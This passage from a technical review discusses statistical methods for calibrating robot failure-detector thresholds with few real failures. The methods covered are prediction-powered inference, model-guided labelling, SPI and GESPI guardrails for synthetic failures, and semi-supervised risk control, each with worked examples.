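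When failures are rare, the model must be very accurate to save many human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) plans sample sizes using ρ², the share of the variation in real outcomes that the predictions explain. With plentiful logs and the best λ, ρ² is also the share of human labels saved. Suppose 5% of runs fail and the model judges 74% of failures and 74% of successes correctly, matching the average balanced accuracy of the best FailBench judge on natural failures. The model would label 28% of runs as failures, and ρ² would be about 0.05, a saving of only 5% of the labels. With λ = 1, the variance would be more than four times that of the human labels alone. A model that recognised 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 1% of successes would save 73% of the labels.

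These figures are for the failure rate. The share of runs that contain a missed failure is harder to estimate, because missed failures are rarer than failures overall and the model may miss the same subtle ones as the detector.

It is tempting to have people check mainly the runs about which the model is unsure. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, studied methods of this kind on eight data sets, including one of 142,404 card payments, 223 of them fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the payments, a random choice would on average find between five and six frauds. The table gives how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true fraud rate:

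| How the payments to check were chosen | Share of intervals containing the true rate |
|---|---|
| At random, without predictions | 92.1% |
| At random, with predictions (prediction-powered inference) | 92.1% |
| Model-guided, deciding on payments in a fixed order | 82.0% |
| Model-guided, choosing from all remaining payments (Pro-Active Inference) | 64.6% |
| Model-guided, a related method (Prediction-Powered Active Testing) | 63.4% |

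The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the guided methods seldom selected them. Wu and colleagues suspect that a sample without any of these frauds makes the estimate too low and the margin of error too small. A failure that both the detector and the model miss could have the same effect. Wu and colleagues' own method had near-correct coverage on the other seven data sets, but on two of them it was less precise than random checking without predictions, whatever the number of labels.

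A safer design is to review every suspicious run and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a robot completes 10,000 runs, 500 of which fail, and the detector misses 50 of those failures and raises 475 false alarms. People review all 925 runs with alarms. The more accurate model above then flags 135 of the 9,075 runs without alarms, including 45 of the missed failures. People review these 135 runs and a random 900 of the remaining 8,940.

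If those 900 contain no failure, which happens about 59% of the time, then with 95% confidence at most 28 failures remain hidden. The miss rate in these 10,000 runs is then at most 73/523, or 14%, compared with a true rate of 10%. This takes 1,960 reviews, while random checking alone would need roughly 3,000 to reach a similar limit. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, because the random sample accounts for failures the model missed. But with the weaker model, people would have to review about 2,400 flagged silent runs, which would cancel the saving.

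The main advantage over SureSim is that reviewing a recording takes much less work than running a paired trial. But the number of failures still limits the precision. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about software that scans records of AI agents for rule violations. If such a scanner catches about 85% of violations, 100 confirmed violations are enough to measure that share to within 8.5 percentage points, but finding 100 may be the main difficulty when violations are rare.

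Logged runs also have to continue as if the detector had raised no alarm. If an alarm stops the robot, an operator can't know whether the run would have failed, and so can't tell a caught failure from a false alarm. Letting runs continue after an alarm may be unacceptable if a failure could injure someone.

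## Can synthetic failures be added to real ones without losing the guarantee?

Suppose an operator has 19 real failures and about a thousand staged ones. The real failures alone give a valid threshold, but it depends on a single unusual score. The staged failures give a more stable threshold, which may be wrong. The guarantee no longer holds if the operator compromises by pooling both sets and taking the k-th lowest score.

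In the earlier gripper example, all 999 staged failures score 0.9, and 99% of real failures score 0.2. Adding 19 real failures that score 0.2 makes a pool of 1,018. For a 5% target, k is 50, and the 50th-lowest score in the pool is 0.9, so the detector still misses 99% of real failures. The rank argument limits misses only across the whole pool. Real failures make up less than 2% of the pool, so the detector can miss all of them and stay within 5%.

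With n real failures, N staged ones and a target miss rate of β, the pooled threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is β(n + N + 1) rounded down. This threshold can't exceed the k-th lowest real score, so the real miss rate is at most k/(n + 1), provided k is no larger than n. With 19 real failures and a 5% target, adding up to 19 staged failures keeps k at 1 and the bound at 5%, and cannot raise the threshold. Adding a twentieth raises k to 2 and the bound to 10%. With 380 or more staged failures, k exceeds the number of real failures and the bound no longer applies.

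### The score transporter

Two recent methods let synthetic data influence the threshold while real data limit how far it can move. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, SPI, for prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to include the true one. In that setting an error occurs when a score is too high, but a failure is missed when its score is too low, so the steps below reverse the direction of the original method.

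1. Take the n real failure scores and the score of a new failure, and sort them. For each rank, work out where a score of that rank would probably fall among the N staged scores if real and staged failures had the same distribution. This range is the rank's window, and it contains the score with probability at least 1 − γ under that assumption. With 19 real failures, 1,000 staged ones and γ = 0.4, the window for the lowest rank runs from about the 10th to the 80th lowest staged score.
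2. Find the new failure's rank among the real ones and replace its score with a neighbouring staged score inside that rank's window. If the score lies outside the window, use the nearer end. This replacement is the score transporter.
3. Compare the transported score with the ordinary threshold computed from staged failures alone, and raise an alarm if it is at or above it.

If the two kinds of failure have similar scores, the miss rate is at most β + γ + d. Here d is an average of total variation distances, taken between the lowest of n + 1 real scores and the lowest of n + 1 staged ones, between the second lowest of each, and so on. The bound is loose at the setting the researchers used. With γ = 0.4 and a 5% target, it allows a miss rate of 45% even if the staged failures are perfect (d = 0). Bashari and colleagues explain that the γ term covers an extreme case where all the real scores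 fall outside their windows. That is unlikely when the two distributions are close, and the researchers often found coverage close to the target.

The worst-case result is more useful. If a rank's whole window lies above the staged threshold, a new failure of that rank sets off the alarm whatever the staged scores are. Exchangeability makes the new failure equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so the miss rate is at most the share of ranks whose windows reach below the threshold. With 19 real failures, 1,000 staged ones and γ = 0.4, only the windows of the two lowest ranks reach below it, so the bound is 2/20, or 10%. This bound holds for any staged failures, but as Bashari and colleagues point out, it would not hold if the two sets were simply mixed.

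They also show that the three steps reduce to computing the synthetic threshold and confining it between two real scores. In the example with 19 real failures, the upper limit is the second-lowest real score, and there is effectively no lower limit. Staged failures that score very low could therefore make the detector raise an alarm almost constantly.

### A guarantee for failures only

The basic version of SPI controls an average over all inputs. A miss rate is an average over failures only, so controlling it requires the label-conditional version, which guarantees coverage separately for each true label. Bashari and colleagues obtain this version by running SPI separately on the real and synthetic examples of each class. For an alarm, this means calibrating only on failed runs.

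An operator could also ask for a separate bound on each failure mode. Each mode would then need its own real failures but could do without its own staged ones. When a class has no synthetic examples, the researchers use the whole synthetic set for it, and the worst-case bound still holds because it doesn't depend on what the synthetic data are.

They tested the label-conditional version on photographs from 30 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Each class had 15 real photographs and 1,000 pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The target was 95% coverage. Fifteen examples are too few for that target, so with real photographs alone every prediction set contained all 30 labels. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions for four of the classes:

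| Class | Coverage, synthetic only | Coverage, SPI | Labels per set, synthetic only | Labels per set, SPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 95.2% | 96.8% | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Beaver | 85.1% | 94.3% | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Siberian husky | 56.7% | 94.1% | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Admiral | 0.6% | 93.6% | 3.6 | 5.8 |

The worst-case bound on coverage here is 15/16, or 93.75%, and coverage for the two classes with the worst synthetic images was almost exactly that. In ImageNet, an admiral is a butterfly, but the generator received only the prompt for a photo of an admiral, so it probably drew naval officers. This is like staging the wrong kind of failure, but the real photographs still kept coverage near 94%.

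The weakening of the guarantee is easier to see at a stricter target of 98%. The worst case with 15 real photographs is again 93.75%, so the error rate could reach 6.25%, about three times the 2% the user asked for. Husky and admiral did reach error rates of about 6%.

### Three runs of the same method

SPI works only with conformal prediction. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, replace the transporter with a wrapper called GESPI, which treats the underlying statistical method as a black box. Given a target error rate α and an extra allowance ε, it runs that method three times:

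- on the real data at level α;
- on the real data at the looser level α + ε, which is the guardrail;
- on the real and synthetic data pooled together, at level α.

For prediction sets, GESPI keeps a label if the first run includes it and at least one of the other two does. The final set always contains the guardrail's set, so its error rate can't exceed α + ε, however poor the synthetic data are. It is also never larger than the first run's set, which comes from real data alone.

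Bashari and colleagues prove that if a method uses synthetic data and keeps its error rate at α for every possible synthetic distribution, some method that ignores the synthetic data achieves essentially the same worst-case error. The guarantee must hold even when the synthetic data are useless, so the method cannot rely on them when they are good. Bashari and colleagues call ε an "admission cost" for the chance to benefit from synthetic data.

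One of their tests uses AlphaFold 2, which predicts proteins' three-dimensional structures and gives a confidence score for each residue, or building block. The task is to withhold the least certain residues so that, on average, no more than a fraction α of a protein's residues are shown with an error above 3 ångströms. The researchers had 38 proteins with known structures and used only 10 for calibration. The synthetic set contained up to 1,000 related proteins whose true structures were unknown, so the researchers used AlphaFold's own error estimates in place of the true errors.

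With α = 5% and ε = 5%, calibration on the 10 real proteins withheld every residue of protein T1029. GESPI withheld 85.6%, and about 7% of the residues were shown with large errors, a rate between the target and the guardrail. For T1078, which AlphaFold predicts well, the share withheld fell from about 91% to 48%, with no large errors among the residues shown. These two proteins are illustrations, and the bound applies to an average. But across ten repetitions, GESPI also withheld less than calibration on the real data alone, and its average error was close to the target.

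Adding synthetic data can also make coverage more stable. In an image test with 15 real photographs per class, coverage for magpies with the guardrail alone fell as low as 60% in some repetitions, while GESPI's coverage stayed much closer to the 95% target. However, synthetic images can look realistic and still be poor calibration data. Bashari and colleagues found the images from a newer generator, FLUX, realistic, but calibration on them alone covered only about 60% of real huskies.

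### Confining an alarm threshold

The following application to robot alarms is derived from the GESPI rule and is not a published result. Let A be the failure-side threshold from the real failures alone at the target β, B the threshold from the same failures at β + ε, and P the pooled threshold at β. Raising a threshold can only add misses, so A is at most B. GESPI's combination then becomes

T = P if P lies between A and B, and otherwise whichever of A and B is nearer.

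T never exceeds B, so the miss rate on real failures is at most β + ε. T is also never below A, so the detector raises no more false alarms than it would with real failures alone.

With 19 real failures and a 5% target, A is the lowest real score. With a 10% guardrail, B is the second lowest, because 0.10 × 20 = 2. The threshold T must lie between A and B. With a 9% guardrail, B would also be the lowest score, so the staged failures would have no effect. In the gripper example, the two lowest real scores are both 0.2, so T is 0.2 and the detector catches every real failure, whereas the pooled threshold would have missed 99% of them.

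GESPI also has a one-sided version that drops the lower limit and uses the smaller of P and B. The table compares the options for 19 real failures with a 10% guardrail, assuming independent scores without ties and a very large number of staged failures:

| Threshold | Average miss rate, staged failures match real ones | Chance that the miss rate exceeds 10%, same case | Average miss rate, staged failures score far too high | Average miss rate, staged failures score far too low |
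|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest real score | 5.0% | 14% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Second-lowest real score | 10.0% | 42% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| GESPI, two-sided | 6.3% | 14% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GESPI, one-sided | 4.5% | 0% | 10.0% | 0%, with an alarm on every run |

The two-sided version reduces false alarms. In the earlier example, where successes score between 0 and 0.4 and real failures between 0.3 and 1.0, the false alarm rate would fall from about 16% to 14%. The threshold also becomes a little steadier, with the standard deviation of the miss rate dropping from 4.8 to 4.0 percentage points. But even with perfect staged failures, the average miss rate is 6.3%, above the target. If all 19 real failures happen to score high, A is too high, and the lower limit prevents the staged failures from correcting it.

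The one-sided version can make that correction. With good staged failures, the standard deviation falls to about one point and the miss rate never exceeds 5%. This is probably the better choice for someone who runs a fleet of robots and fears an unlucky calibration set, although bad staged failures could make the alarm useless by setting it off constantly. In this version, the staged failures only add caution to a bound that the real failures already provide. An operator who accepts a 10% worst case could use the second-lowest real score as the threshold, and the staged failures can only lower it from there.

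With 8 real failures the gain is much larger, because the operator gets a working detector instead of a constant alarm. At a 5% target, 0.05 × 9 is less than 1, so the real data alone force an alarm on every run. A 12% guardrail gives 0.12 × 9 = 1.08, so B is the lowest real score and T can be anywhere up to B. The worst-case miss rate is 1/9, or 11.1%. If the staged failures match the real ones, the average miss rate is 4.1%, and T equals the staged threshold about two times in three. A 10% guardrail would need at least 9 real failures, because with 8, 0.10 × 9 is less than 1.

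If there are no real failures, A and B both result in an alarm on every run, and so does T, no matter how many staged failures are added.

### What the real failures still have to satisfy

The guardrail makes no assumption about the staged failures, but it requires the real failures to be exchangeable with future ones. If the policy changes or the robot moves to a different workplace, β + ε is no longer a bound. Neither method can detect this, because both use the real failures as the standard for limiting everything else.

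How the operator found the real failures also matters. If people notice most failures because an earlier version of the detector raised an alarm, the recorded failures are mainly those that score high. Both A and B are then too high, and the set is missing the failures that raise no alarm, which the operator most needs to catch. A random sample of all runs, including those without alarms, avoids this problem.

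The staged failures can be chosen much more freely because their scores may depend on the real calibration failures in any way. An operator can therefore look at both sets and discard staged failures that seem unrealistic. For SPI, Bashari and colleagues tested a version that compares each synthetic group's score distribution with that of the real examples and keeps the closest groups, though the number kept has to be fixed in advance. They also describe stretching and shifting the synthetic scores to fit the real ones. GESPI's guardrail allows any such adjustment, even one that uses the same real data twice.

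This suits staged failures that start from real ones, such as FailureGen's clips, which transfer the motion of a recorded failure into a new scene. Both the clips and the original recordings can be used for calibration. But neither can be used to train the detector, because training would change how it scores the real calibration failures, and they would no longer be exchangeable with new ones. The operator also has to choose β and ε before looking at the real scores, because trying several guardrails and keeping the one with the fewest false alarms would void the guarantee at the level finally chosen.

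Bashari and colleagues suggest setting ε to a fraction of the target, such as a fifth or a half. That doesn't work with 19 real failures, because the threshold moves in steps of 1/20. At a 5% target, the smallest useful ε is therefore 5%, as large as the target itself. They also suggest first testing whether the synthetic error rate differs clearly from the real one, and using only the real data if it does. With so few real failures, this test would detect only large differences.

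β + ε limits only the average miss rate over possible calibration sets. The operator can get a stronger guarantee by choosing B differently. With 22 real failures, setting B to their lowest score gives a miss rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence, because 0.9²² is just below 0.1. Since T never exceeds B, the same guarantee holds for T, whatever staged failures helped to set it.

None of the experiments in the SPI and GESPI papers involves a robot. They cover images, medical spending, protein structures, math problems for language models and the inner workings of an image model. The experiment closest to failure detection looks for outliers in tables of data, such as fraudulent card payments, and GESPI controls how often normal cases are flagged. This corresponds to limiting false alarms, and it is calibrated on normal cases, which are plentiful for robots. Simeone and Romano do name robotics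 among the fields that are short of data, and they list simulators and digital twins (simulated copies of a real environment) among the sources that could fill the gap.

### Setting thresholds from unlabelled runs

Real runs that nobody has labelled can also extend a small calibration set. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a model to predict the missing labels and correct its average error with the labelled examples, as the rectifier does for simulated outcomes. For each candidate threshold, they compute the corrected error rate and add a margin for chance to get an upper limit. They start from the safest threshold, move to looser ones as long as the upper limit stays below the target, and stop at the first that fails. The chosen threshold meets the target with probability 1 − δ.

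The margin is hard to set because the estimate combines many guessed labels with a few true ones. One way is to bound the two parts separately and add the results, which splits the permitted error probability δ between them. Einbinder and colleagues instead divide the unlabelled examples into as many blocks as there are labelled examples and attach one block to each labelled example. The combined values are independent and identically distributed, so a single standard inequality can bound their average using all of δ. For binary errors, they keep the two separate bounds because exact binomial limits are then available. In their tests, the separate bounds worked better for these errors when there were few labels.

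The methods were tested on ImageNet with a target of 85% coverage at 90% confidence, using guessed labels from a classifier with about 81% accuracy. Treating those guesses as true broke the guarantee. The classifier always scores its own first choice at least as high as the true label, so the estimated error rate came out too low. The corrected versions with exact margins kept the guarantee. With 130 labelled images, a version with an approximate margin fell below 85% coverage in 18% of repetitions, above the 10% allowed.

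Semi-supervised control assumes that the labelled and unlabelled runs come from the same distribution, so staged failures can't serve as the extra data. If that assumption holds, bad guesses at the missing labels only make the result less precise, as a poor simulator does. GESPI allows extra data from any source, but its guarantee may weaken by up to ε.

A miss rate is also harder to calibrate because we need to know which runs failed, and we don't know this for unlabelled runs. Bashari and colleagues raise this problem for label-conditional guarantees in general. The earlier reformulation of the limit β as a single average over all runs avoids the problem, because Einbinder and colleagues' general method can bound that average at each threshold.

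However, semi-supervised control would need about 1,200 labelled runs even if the model guessed every label correctly, by the same calculation as for paired trials. At the 5% failure rate assumed there, 380 runs yield on average the 19 real failures that GESPI needs for a 10% guardrail, although GESPI's bound holds only on average. Semi-supervised control is more attractive when a policy fails often or when people can label recordings cheaply.
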